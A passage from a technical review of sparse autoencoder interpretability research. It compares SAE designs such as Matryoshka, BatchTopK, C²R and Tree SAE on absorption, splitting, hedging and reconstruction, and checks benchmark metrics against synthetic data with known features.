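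In language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure mixing indirectly, by averaging the absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. Latents that share an unwanted component should point in more similar directions. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and k-sparse probes performed best near that L0. Most of the public SAEs they looked up have an L0 below 100.

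Absorption also makes decoders more similar, because absorbing latents for the same letter all contain some of that letter's direction. Absorption increases at low L0 too, so higher similarity can indicate that L0 is too low, but it can't distinguish this kind of mixing from absorption.

An L0 of 200 is well above the range of 25 to 100 where letter latents had their best average F1 in the spelling study. The credit rule may explain part of this difference, because the probes in *Sparse but Wrong* could combine 16 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, while each letter score came from one. The tasks and the SAEs also differed. There may also be no single best L0. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents had become cleaner while others mixed more features.

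### Does an absorbing latent deserve credit for the general variable?

The latent for "short" arguably deserves some credit for "starts with S", because its decoder adds the S direction and the model's answer in the spelling test depended on that component. A rule that gives the latent no credit scores the dictionary as if it did not represent the first letter of "short".

Judged by when it fires, though, the latent detects only "short". When it fires, the word always starts with S, but this would be equally true of a latent for "short" that carried no spelling information. When it doesn't fire, the word may or may not start with S.

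Causal tests do not settle which latent should be credited with a concept. *HiPACE* took categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in hierarchies, and added directions for them to the activations of Pythia-160M. Adding the direction for a general category made the model favour that category, but the direction for one of its members had the same median effect. A latent's effect on the output can therefore show that it carries a general concept without showing that it represents that concept.

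The credit a latent gets should depend on the purpose of the score. If the score measures what information the dictionary keeps, the absorbing latent should count for S on the inputs where it fires. If it measures how well a person can detect words that start with S, the latent should not count as a general S detector. For editing, the latent's component along the S direction is the relevant part, since switching off the whole latent would also remove "short".

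### Giving credit in fractions

In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) offer a way to divide credit between latents instead of giving it all to one. They use optimal transport to compare two dictionaries trained at the same place in a model. This method is usually pictured as moving piles of earth into holes with the least total work. Here each latent in the first dictionary is a pile, and each latent in the second is a hole.

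The size of a pile is the latent's energy, its average squared activity $\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]$, as a share of the dictionary's total. All decoder directions have length 1, so that energies are comparable. The main version of the method sets the cost of moving energy from latent j to latent k at

$$c_{jk} = 2 - 2s_{jk}.$$

Here $s_{jk}$ measures how closely the two latents' activities match, and equals the average product of the activities divided by the square root of the product of the two energies. The cost is 0 if the two latents always fire in proportion and 2 if they never fire together. A transport plan specifies how much energy moves from each latent to each other latent. It must empty every pile and fill every hole exactly, and the method seeks the plan with the lowest total cost. In practice, the method adds a small term that spreads the energy out and guarantees a unique solution.

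Suppose one latent with energy $m$ in the first dictionary splits into parts with energies $m_i$ in the second. Each part receives the share $m_i/m$, which depends on how strongly it fires as well as how often. For example, suppose a "starts with L" latent fires at strength 1 on 60 lower-case words and at strength 2 on 40 upper-case words. If it splits by case, the parts have energies in the ratio 60 to 160, so the upper-case latent gets 73% of the credit even though it fires on only 40% of the words.

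The absorption model compares a dictionary with separate general and specific latents to one in which the specific latent has absorbed the general one. Let φ be the share of the general latent's energy that falls on inputs with the specific feature. In the toy data from the original absorption study, the general feature is present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always at equal strength, so φ is 0.20. The cheapest plan, before dividing by the total energy of 0.30, is:

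| | To the main latent | To the absorbing latent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the clean general latent | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| From the clean specific latent | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The main latent gets 80% of the credit for the general feature, which equals its recall here because the strengths are equal. The absorbing latent gets the other 20%, even though the table's columns show that half of its energy comes from the general feature.

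Suvorikova and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between two SAEs trained on a tiny model of children's stories. Two latents respond most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about family, 98.75% of the first latent's energy goes to the second, but this accounts for only 54.76% of the second latent's energy. A match table with one entry per latent would not show this difference.

The method is very hard to use in practice as a credit rule for reference variables because it needs a second dictionary in which the features are already separate, and nobody has one for a language model. In synthetic data, an experimenter could in principle use the true features as that dictionary.

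The formulas for splitting and absorption also hold only in a restricted problem that includes just the latents involved. In a full dictionary, all latents compete for the same energy. The absorption result also assumes that the two features keep a constant ratio of strengths where they occur together, and it gives exactly φ only as the spreading term shrinks to zero.

A transport plan also has to assign all the energy to some latent, even if the second dictionary has lost some of the information. Suppose the main latent in the toy example still failed to fire on the specific cases, but the specific latent carried none of the general direction. The optimal plan would still assign 4% of the general latent's energy to the specific latent to make the totals match. Detecting that part of the general feature was missing would require a reconstruction check alongside the fractions.

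The fractions also depend on the text. In 91 of 120 tests, Suvorikova and colleagues found a significant difference between stories about animals and stories about family, although the SAEs were the same. For example, if "short" appears more often in the test set, φ rises, and so does the absorbing latent's share of the credit for S. A large fraction also doesn't prove that two latents mean the same thing or affect the model in the same way. The usual cost function depends only on when and how strongly latents fire, and two latents can fire in perfect proportion while their decoder directions are at right angles.

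## Which dictionaries look best on language models under each rule?

No SAE design ranks first on every measure, and the ranking depends on how many latents the scoring rule allows per concept. The main evidence is SAEBench, for which Karvonen and colleagues trained seven designs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. They used activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and an L0 from 20 to about 1,000.

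The oldest design is the ReLU SAE, which penalizes total activity. P-annealing changes the form of that penalty during training. TopK and BatchTopK keep only the largest activities, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and the Gated SAE computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. The seventh design, Matryoshka, is a BatchTopK SAE with a different loss.

### Reconstruction

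To score reconstruction, Karvonen and colleagues replace the model's activations with the SAE's output and measure how well the model still predicts the next token. A score of 1 means it predicts as well as before, and 0 means it predicts as badly as with those activations set to zero.

Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK did best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, the designs did nearly equally well, except for p-annealing and ReLU, which still did worse.

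This measure uses all the latents at once, so splitting and absorption don't lower a dictionary's score and can raise it at a fixed L0. A dictionary whose design prevents them should therefore reconstruct slightly worse.

### How Matryoshka training protects a general latent

The Matryoshka SAE takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents with five nested levels. The first level contains the first 2,048 latents, the second contains the first 6,144, and the last contains all of them. Each level has to reconstruct the activation vector without the latents outside it, and the loss adds up the five errors:

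$$\sum_{m} \|a - \hat{a}_m\|^2$$

Here $\hat{a}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. A latent in the first group affects all five errors, while one in the last group affects only the last error, so training tends to put broadly useful latents first.

The earlier example of "short" shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the first level and the "short" latent comes later. The activation vector is $f_1 + f_2$, and δ is the share of $f_1$ that has moved to the "short" latent. In an ordinary SAE, δ doesn't affect the reconstruction. The first level can't use the "short" latent, so it reconstructs only $(1-\delta)f_1$, and the squared error is $1 + \delta^2$. Full absorption (δ = 1) raises the error on that word from 1 to 2.

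The protection works only if the two latents are in different levels. If they share a level, every reconstruction includes both or neither, and training favors absorption as much as before. Drawing new level sizes at random for each training batch would avoid fixed boundaries, but Bussmann and colleagues found this did no better than fixed levels on their measures.

They also looked at a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its latent for female names still fired on both names.

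On Gemma-2-2B, they compared Matryoshka with BatchTopK at an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of latents per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training Matryoshka with five levels took about 50% longer. The reduction in absorption is very large relative to the loss of two percentage points in reconstruction. Matryoshka also beat BatchTopK at every L0 on 35 tasks unrelated to spelling when a probe could use only one latent, so missing letter latents are unlikely to be the main reason for its low absorption rate.

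The number of levels affects how much reconstruction quality the design loses. With three levels instead of five, the SAE preserved the model's predictions better but had more absorption. Ten levels reduced absorption slightly compared with five, but made predictions and interpretability scores much worse. A Matryoshka SAE with a single level is a BatchTopK SAE.

### From one latent to five hundred

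At an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka came first on five of SAEBench's eight measures. The table covers the 65,000-latent dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B.

| Measure | Latents that count | Best design | Where the order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | all | BatchTopK, below an L0 of 100 | most designs are level from 100 to 500 |
| Sparse probing | 1 | Matryoshka | ReLU leads above an L0 of 200 |
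| Absorption | the main latents for a letter | Matryoshka | often not the best above an L0 of 200 |
| Removing a misleading cue | 20 | Matryoshka | order holds for 5 to 50 latents but not for 500 |
| Removing one class | 20 | Matryoshka | order holds for 5 to 50 latents but not for 500 |

Matryoshka's other first place was on RAVEL, which tests whether changing some latents can make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in while still outputting French as the language spoken there. A learned mask selects the latents, so RAVEL doesn't fix their number in advance.

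**Probing.** The probing tasks include recognising a person's profession from a biography and the language of a document. Karvonen and colleagues found that the designs' scores fell within a narrow range. The number of latents the probe uses can matter more than the design. Using the same 65,000-latent Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin measured an accuracy of 0.72 with one latent and 0.85 with five. In SAEBench, the SAEs' lead over principal component analysis, a standard non-sparse method, also grew substantially when the probe went from one latent to five.

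ReLU SAEs are the best single-latent detectors at a high L0, even though they do badly on most other measures. This may be partly because SAEBench averages each latent's activity over a passage of up to 128 tokens before training the probe. A latent for French that fails to fire on some French words will still have a high average over a French passage. The test therefore barely measures how reliably a latent fires on individual words, which is what absorption affects.

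**Absorption.** SAEBench ranks ReLU dictionaries last on absorption, whereas Zhang and colleagues found much less absorption in them than in wide Top-K dictionaries with a low L0. Different measures probably explain much of this reversal. SAEBench's graded score can count a letter as absorbed when the dictionary has no latent for it, as was the case in many sparse ReLU dictionaries. If so, ReLU's low rank reflects true misses as well as absorption.

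**Removing a concept.** In the other two tests, Karvonen and colleagues switch off a fixed number of latents and check whether this removes a concept. For spurious correlation removal (SCR), they train a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it partly relies on gender. They then switch off the latents most relevant to gender and test the classifier on a balanced set. If accuracy was 60% before the latents were switched off, 74% afterwards, and 95% for a classifier trained on balanced data, the score is (74 − 60)/(95 − 60), or 0.40.

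Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one probe for each of several classes, such as dentists and attorneys. Karvonen and colleagues switch off the latents most important for one class, then compare the drop in accuracy of that class's probe with the average drop for the other probes. A good score requires the chosen latents to contain most of what that class's probe uses and little of what the other probes use.

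The order of the designs stayed the same between 5 and 50 latents. If Matryoshka's advantage came only from fitting each concept into one latent, the other designs should have caught up as more latents were counted. The order no longer held at 500 latents, possibly because that many are enough to collect even badly split concepts, but removing 500 latents also removes much else. Chanin found that both scores at 500 fall as an SAE trains, so the order there is weak evidence about quality.

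### Width, L0 and the choice of model

In every design, wider dictionaries reconstructed better and had more interpretable latents, but absorption also got worse, though only slightly in Matryoshka. On SCR with 20 latents, most designs got worse as they grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while Matryoshka generally improved.

Removing 20 latents takes out a smaller share of a larger dictionary, which could by itself lower the SCR score. Karvonen and colleagues therefore compared widths with 5 to 500 latents removed, and most designs without nested levels still got worse as width increased. ReLU was an exception, improving with width but starting from the lowest scores of any design. They also tested Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to a million latents and found the same pattern, in which reconstruction improved but absorption, SCR and TPP got worse.

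L0 matters as much as width. At an L0 above 200, Matryoshka SAEs are often no better than other designs. Absorption is lower at a high L0, so the nested levels have less of it to prevent. TPP and RAVEL scores were highest above an L0 of 400, while interpretability was often better at a low L0. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

The advantage also depends on the model. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka's lead on SCR disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues think the small model may represent professions and similar concepts too weakly for the test to work. Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage on the chess model either, whether they scored each property by its best latent or reconstructed the board from many latents. Above an L0 of 150, Matryoshka did somewhat worse than the other designs. Bussmann and colleagues point out that 150 active latents is a lot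 for a model with 512 dimensions. That could explain the decline, but not the lack of an advantage at a lower L0.

### Less absorption, more hedging

The first level of a Matryoshka SAE is in effect a narrow dictionary, so it is prone to hedging. The part of the loss that prevents absorption therefore also encourages hedging.

The two problems push the general latent's encoder in opposite directions. In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues try to make them cancel by giving each level's error a weight $\beta_m$:

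$$\sum_{m} \beta_m \|a - \hat{a}_m\|^2$$

The "balance Matryoshka SAE" was tested on a toy model with one general feature, present in 25% of inputs, and three specific features, each present in 15% of the inputs that contain the general one. The SAE's first level had a single latent. When the first level's error had zero weight, ordinary absorption occurred. When only that error could shape the latent, the latent hedged. With a weight of 0.25, the SAE recovered all four features almost perfectly.

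Chanin and colleagues then made the specific features occur at different rates, on 2%, 20% and 50% of the general feature's inputs. The best weight, about 0.17, still left slight absorption of the rarest feature and slight hedging of the most common one. A single weight can't suit every pair of features, so they suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

The Gemma-2-2B dictionaries had five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and were trained at an L0 of 40. The outermost level had a weight of 1, and each inner level's weight was that of the next level out times a fixed multiplier. A multiplier of 0 gives an ordinary SAE, and a multiplier of 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE. At 0.75, the weights from the inside out are 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1.

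Across ten training runs per setting, a multiplier of about 0.75 gave better results than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on splitting, sparse probing and TPP, and it kept absorption low. SCR scores were better at higher multipliers. Chanin and colleagues could not explain why SCR differed from TPP, since the two are supposed to measure much the same thing.

Bussmann and colleagues had also tried smaller weights for the inner levels, proportional to the number of latents each level adds, and decided against them. With five levels, this roughly halves the weight at each step inwards, a much steeper fall than with a multiplier of 0.75. The SAE then preserved the model's predictions about as well as BatchTopK but did worse on absorption and SCR. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Bussmann and colleagues tested a more extreme setting, and one of the two measures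 they cite against it is SCR, on which heavier inner weights also gave better results in the hedging study.

The evidence that Matryoshka SAEs hedge on language models is still indirect. It consists of the better scores at a multiplier of 0.75, the toy model, and the heavy hedging in narrow ordinary dictionaries. No SAEBench measure isolates hedging, so a standard Matryoshka SAE can get an excellent absorption score while its general latents contain parts of other features.

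### C²R and orthogonal dictionaries

Two newer designs try to reduce absorption without nested levels. OrtSAE, from Korznikov and colleagues, penalizes latents whose decoder directions are too similar. C²R, the batch-wide penalty from Jin and colleagues, also considers how active the latents are. It pairs each latent with the one whose direction is most similar, sums a measure of the two latents' activity over the batch, and multiplies that sum by the square of their similarity. The penalty therefore barely affects latents that point in unrelated directions.

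Jin and colleagues compared the designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The first three columns are averages over five training runs. The reconstruction score is 1 if replacing the activations with their reconstructions leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged.

| Design | Reconstruction | Latents per letter | Absorption | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
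| BatchTopK | 0.9621 | 1.10 | 0.191 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| Matryoshka | 0.9597 | 1.07 | 0.036 | 0.117 | 0.037 |
| OrtSAE | 0.9615 | 1.06 | 0.082 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| C²R | 0.9628 | 1.04 | 0.066 | 0.105 | 0.023 |

C²R cuts BatchTopK's absorption by about two thirds without worsening reconstruction. Matryoshka's absorption is clearly lower than C²R's, with no overlap between their 95% confidence intervals, although the paper at one point describes C²R's as the best in this comparison. The paper's more careful claim is that C²R does best among designs that keep BatchTopK's level of reconstruction, but even this is uncertain because the intervals for C²R and OrtSAE overlap considerably. Matryoshka also loses very little reconstruction here (0.0024).

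The differences in splitting are small. An average of 1.10 latents per letter means about 28.5 main latents for 26 letters, compared with 27 for C²R. At an L0 of 40, BatchTopK used three latents per letter, so a new design had much more splitting to remove.

The strength of C²R's penalty is a compromise, much like the number of levels in a Matryoshka SAE. Jin and colleagues tried five strengths and chose the strongest that did not harm reconstruction. Doubling that strength lowered absorption from 0.059 to 0.043 in those tests, but it also lowered reconstruction from 0.963 to 0.952.

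The results on larger models are mixed. At layer 20 of Llama-3-8B, absorption was 0.147 for BatchTopK, 0.041 for C²R and 0.035 for Matryoshka. At the same layer of Qwen3-8B, C²R had the lowest rate, 0.002, but BatchTopK's was only 0.007, so there was almost no absorption to prevent.

Some of these tests are close to the designs' training objectives. Jin and colleagues also report the average similarity between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour, which was 0.10 for C²R, 0.19 for Matryoshka and 0.33 for BatchTopK. C²R and OrtSAE penalize exactly this similarity, so their low values mainly confirm that the training worked. The absorption score is a better test because the SAEs never see the letter labels, although C²R was designed to reduce absorption. SCR and TPP are further from the training objective. C²R came second to Matryoshka on both, but Chanin's audit found both measures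 unreliable.

### A dictionary built as a tree

*Tree SAE* (2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each latent below the top level has one parent and can fire only if its parent fires. During training, the method periodically takes latents that never fire and moves them to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the upper levels must reconstruct the input on their own.

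Under this rule, a child latent can't fully absorb its parent, because the child can't fire while the parent is off. It can still partly absorb the parent, which only has to fire weakly. A latent can also absorb a feature that isn't its parent. For example, the word "short" starts with S and also describes length, but a tree gives the "short" latent only one parent. If that parent is a latent for words about length, the "short" latent can still fire in place of the latent for S.

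On GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of about 24,000 latents and an L0 from 32 to 80, Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption, and both did better than TopK. With about 6,000 latents, Tree SAEs did better than Matryoshka. Tree SAEs also reconstructed better than the other two, but they had many more latents that never fire, which the paper attributes to their rigid structure.

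Their clearest lead was on a measure of hierarchy that the same paper introduced. For each proposed parent and child, the researchers train a probe to recognise the inputs on which the child fires. The pair counts as a real hierarchy if the decoder directions of both latents are among the five most similar to the probe's direction.

The measure addresses a weakness in the older method, which only checks whether the parent fires whenever the child does. In one case, a latent for political words such as "Republican" passed the older test as a child of a latent for times such as "weekdays" and "morning", because the time latent fired very weakly on the political words. But the Tree SAE's loss pushes parents and children to meet the new condition, so its lead is not independent evidence that it is better for other purposes.

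The same experiments included the Matching Pursuit SAE, which selects latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. It had the best reconstruction of the designs tested but did much worse than TopK on both splitting and absorption. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction would therefore have chosen the worst dictionary for finding a single latent per concept.

### Choosing a dictionary for a particular use

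For a **single detector** on a model similar to Gemma-2-2B, a Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of about 50 to 150 is the best starting point. The version with a multiplier of 0.75 looks slightly better, particularly if the latent will also be used to change the model's behaviour, where a mixed direction does more harm. The detector's precision and recall on the concept still need to be tested at the level where it will be used, because a latent that recognises French passages well may be unreliable on individual French words. If only whole passages matter, a wide ReLU SAE with an L0 above 200 is also worth trying.

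A **full list of latents for a concept** should be short and leave out nothing important. Matryoshka is the first choice here too, because it leads on the removal tests with 5 to 50 latents. C²R is a good alternative where reconstruction also matters. A wide BatchTopK or TopK dictionary may contain the same information, but at a low L0 that information can be spread over dozens of latents for individual words. Tree SAE usefully lists each latent's children, although the published tests cover only GPT-2 Small.

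For **faithful reconstruction**, BatchTopK is the safest choice below an L0 of 100, and wider dictionaries usually do better than narrow ones. Adding C²R's penalty seems to barely reduce reconstruction quality and makes the latents easier to use later. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most designs differ so little that the choice can rest on absorption or training compute. Matching Pursuit may reconstruct even better, but it suits only work that doesn't require interpreting individual latents.

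## Do the rankings hold where the true features are known?

The rankings hold only in part. In the largest synthetic benchmark, Matryoshka SAEs recover features best and reconstruct poorly, as they do on language models. But a second team trained the same design on the same synthetic data and found it came last. Synthetic data also let researchers check the scores themselves, because a good score should rank dictionaries by how well they recover the true features.

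### How SynthSAEBench builds its data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give each of their 16,384 features a random direction in a 768-dimensional space. They arrange 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below its root, and every feature above the bottom level has four children. For example, "animal" might have "dog" and "bird" among its children. The other 5,504 features have no parent or children.

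The program creates an activation vector in four steps:

1. It draws a random number for each feature, with mild correlations between features, and switches a feature on if its number passes a threshold. The thresholds make some features common and others rare, with intended frequencies from 40% of inputs down to 0.05%.
2. It switches off every child whose parent is off, and keeps at most one of any four siblings.
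3. It gives each remaining feature a strength, usually around 4 or 5. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.
4. It adds up the features' directions, weighted by strength, and adds a fixed bias.

The average vector in the benchmark contains 34 features, compared with 0.4 in the toy model of absorption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each. They trained each SAE on 200 million vectors, with L0 ranging from 15 to 45 and five random seeds per setting.

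### Good reconstruction, poor recovery

Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, and the best MCC (the average similarity between decoder directions and the features paired with them), but they explained relatively little of the variance. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were close to each other on all three measures. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the vectors best but had poor F1 and MCC.

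To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features' directions overlap more. The greater overlap made reconstruction worse for every design except Matching Pursuit, which explained more of the variance while its F1 and MCC fell. When directions overlap this much, some latent will by chance fit the error left by earlier latents, even if its feature is absent, so a Matching Pursuit SAE can reduce the error without finding the right features.

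As in the spelling studies, higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. The order of the designs stayed broadly the same when the researchers changed the correlations, the feature frequencies or the depth of the trees. Stronger correlations slightly lowered F1 and usually improved reconstruction, as expected from hedging. The order did change when feature strengths varied widely. The plain L1 SAE then had the best MCC, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have no explanation for this.

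Logistic regression probes trained on the same vectors reached an average F1 of 0.974, so the information was available to the SAEs. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, which had labels and a separately tuned threshold for each feature, whereas a latent counted as firing whenever its activity was above zero. The probe average also covers the 4,096 most frequent features, while the SAE average covers whichever features the latents match best.

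### What these scores reward

Because MCC allows one latent per feature and F1 is an average over latents, neither score penalises a dictionary this narrow for the features it leaves out. The averages can also hide severe absorption. The 4,096 most frequent features comprise all 128 roots, their 512 children, their 2,048 grandchildren and 1,408 features from the bottom level. If a dictionary learned exactly these, only 992 of its latents would represent a parent whose children also have latents, so only those 992 could lose recall to such children. If all 992 had an F1 of 0.5 and every other latent scored perfectly, the average would be about 0.88, the same as Matryoshka's. That average is therefore compatible with general latents that work badly. The published averages don't separate parents from children, so absorption's share of the shortfall from a perfect score is unknown.

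The narrow dictionary also encourages hedging, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard clean recovery under these conditions as the goal.

A follow-up post, *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), helps show how width affects each score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed and tested changes to the SAE in a loop. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97, about the level of the probes, within another day, while MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. In a comment on the post, Bussmann reported an F1 of 0.989 from a different method, which keeps a latent active only if removing it would hurt the reconstruction enough.

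A dictionary with a quarter as many latents as there are features can still have latents that fire almost exactly when they should, but its decoder directions are harder to get right. In the post, a decoder of the same width was trained on the true activities, so that every latent fired perfectly, and it still reached an MCC of only about 0.87. A dictionary of the 4,096 true directions would score 1 but reconstruct the vectors less well, because mixing in parts of the missing features reduces the error. Hedging therefore accounts for much of the shortfall in MCC and can leave F1 almost unchanged, as it did in the toy SAE with one latent.

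### Does probing track true recovery?

Chanin used the same synthetic data to audit SAEBench. The audit covered 35 SAEs, one for each combination of five designs and seven values of L0. For each SAE, Chanin trained k-sparse probes on 92 yes/no questions about the features and compared the probes' accuracy with the SAE's MCC and F1.

Some questions concern a single feature. Others combine two or three, because a human concept may not correspond to one feature in the model. The audit's example is "is letter L", which might really be "is capital L or lowercase l". Some combinations use "and", so they cover cases like "striped belly", which a union of latents can't express.

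The table gives Spearman correlations between probe accuracy and MCC. A value of 1 means both measures rank the SAEs in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means the orders are reversed. "Common" features are the 4,096 most frequent ones, which a dictionary of this width should learn.

| Target | 1 latent | 4 latents | 16 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
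| Combination of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Combination of common and rare features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| One rare feature (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

For a single feature, a probe with one or four latents ranks the SAEs fairly well, but a probe with 16 latents ranks them less well. With 16, the test is so easy that accuracy is above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although their MCCs range from 0.56 to 0.79.

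For combinations, the correlation rises steadily with the number of latents. A dictionary with clean latents for "capital L" and "lowercase l" has recovered both features, but a probe limited to one latent scores it too low on "letter L". The rising correlation is good evidence for allowing several latents when the variable is broader than the model's features. But researchers working on a language model rarely know whether a variable is one feature or several, so they should look at more than one value of k.

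Agreement with F1 was weaker. For single common features, it was 0.31 with one latent and −0.22 with 16. Weak false firings lower a latent's F1, but a probe can ignore them because it learns its own threshold. A latent with a good probing score may therefore still be an unreliable detector for someone who only checks whether it fires.

Probing also doesn't use the decoder, although an absorbing latent differs from an ordinary word-specific one in its decoder direction. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, probing accuracy with five latents barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857. The score on RAVEL, which edits the model's activations and so depends on the decoder, fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

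### The removal tests do worse

Matryoshka's lead on SAEBench rests partly on SCR and TPP, the two tests that remove a concept by switching off latents. In the synthetic version, TPP with 10 latents had almost no correlation (−0.03) with MCC, which measures recovery of the true features. SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.65 with 10 latents but −0.64 with 500, where dictionaries that recovered the features better tended to score worse.

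Even with 10 latents removed, SCR ranked 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above an artificial dictionary that had the true directions and fired perfectly. Its correlation also varied between 0.90 and −0.10 when Chanin changed the feature frequencies or strengths, although each of those experiments used only five trained SAEs. Chanin recommends abandoning both SCR and TPP. That may be slightly too harsh on SCR when few latents are removed, since its correlation on the standard data was still positive at 20 latents, the number used in the comparison that Matryoshka led. TPP's results are very weak evidence in Matryoshka's favor.

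The audit did not include the absorption score, on which Matryoshka's advantage is largest. The synthetic trees would suit checking that score well, because the experimenter knows every parent and child and could count directly how often a child's latent replaces its parent's.

### Similar dictionaries are hard to rank

Scores agree better with each other when the SAEs are very different. Across four SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, the average correlation between SAEBench's scores was 0.44. Across four versions of Matryoshka that differed only in how many nested levels each training step used, it was 0.08.

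On the four similar SAEs, the rankings from probing with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4, so changing k partly reversed the order. Two random orders of four items have a correlation of −0.4 or lower more than a third of the time, so this result shows that the two settings did not agree, but not that they favour opposite kinds of dictionary.

Chanin trained each of the four versions from three random seeds. For 9 of the 34 scores, including probing with one latent, a different version scored best on each seed. Picking the winners at random would produce about 13 such cases on average, so we can't conclude much from the count alone.

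In SAEBench's original one-latent probing test, the choice of SAE design accounted for 5% of the variance in scores and the training seed for 71%. In a newer version with 113 datasets instead of 5, the design accounted for 27% and the seed for 8%. If a paper trains one SAE per design and reports a small gain on the original test, the gain may therefore be due to a lucky seed. A lucky seed is a less likely explanation for the gap in absorption between Matryoshka and BatchTopK, which is large and which Jin and colleagues found across five training runs.

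### Three features out of 3,200

The most striking failure comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Each feature appeared independently in 0.625% of inputs, so the average input contained 20. Their SAEs matched the data, with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20.

The BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 true features matched a decoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka did similarly badly. TopK, which keeps exactly 20 latents active on every input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

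Absorption can explain almost none of this, because the data contain no hierarchy of features. When one feature is present, any other given feature is also present only 0.6% of the time, so a latent that included part of another feature's direction would add an error on nearly every input where it fired.

Splitting is just as unlikely. The dictionaries had no spare latents, and a latent for one particular pair of features would be useful on about one input in 25,600. TopK succeeded, so the information was present and the dictionary was large enough. The other designs seem to have learned a different set of directions that fits the data moderately well. An SAE with 20 active latents for a 100-dimensional vector has a lot of freedom to do that.

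In a second experiment, the features' frequencies ranged from about 0.0003% to 6%. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

Splitting could play some part here. Two features that each appear in 6% of inputs occur together in about 0.4% of them, roughly nine times as often as the typical feature appears. A latent for that pair may therefore reduce the loss more than a latent for a rare feature, so combinations of common features could take up latents that would otherwise represent rare ones. Korznikov and colleagues did not look for such combinations. The rare features would still be true misses unless their directions survive as mixtures of other latents, which applying a probe to the reconstruction would test.

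### A different order on the same benchmark

Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four designs on SynthSAEBench. They measured recovery as the average similarity between each true feature and its closest learned direction.

| Design | Variance explained, L0 20 | Recovery, L0 20 | Variance explained, L0 100 | Recovery, L0 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
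| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka ranks last in this table, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found it best. Better reconstruction is also associated with better recovery here, the opposite of what they reported. The two studies agree only that Matryoshka reconstructs relatively poorly.

Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting rankings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, so its first place doesn't contradict their results, but the order of the other three does. The two measures have different names and may also be calculated differently. If Korznikov and colleagues averaged over all 16,384 features, a dictionary with 4,096 latents that each matched a different feature perfectly would score only about 0.36, since three quarters of the features would have only a chance match. Latents that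 each mixed four features equally would score about 0.5, still well below TopK's 0.83. With that averaging, TopK's score would require a much wider dictionary, in which hedging should matter less.

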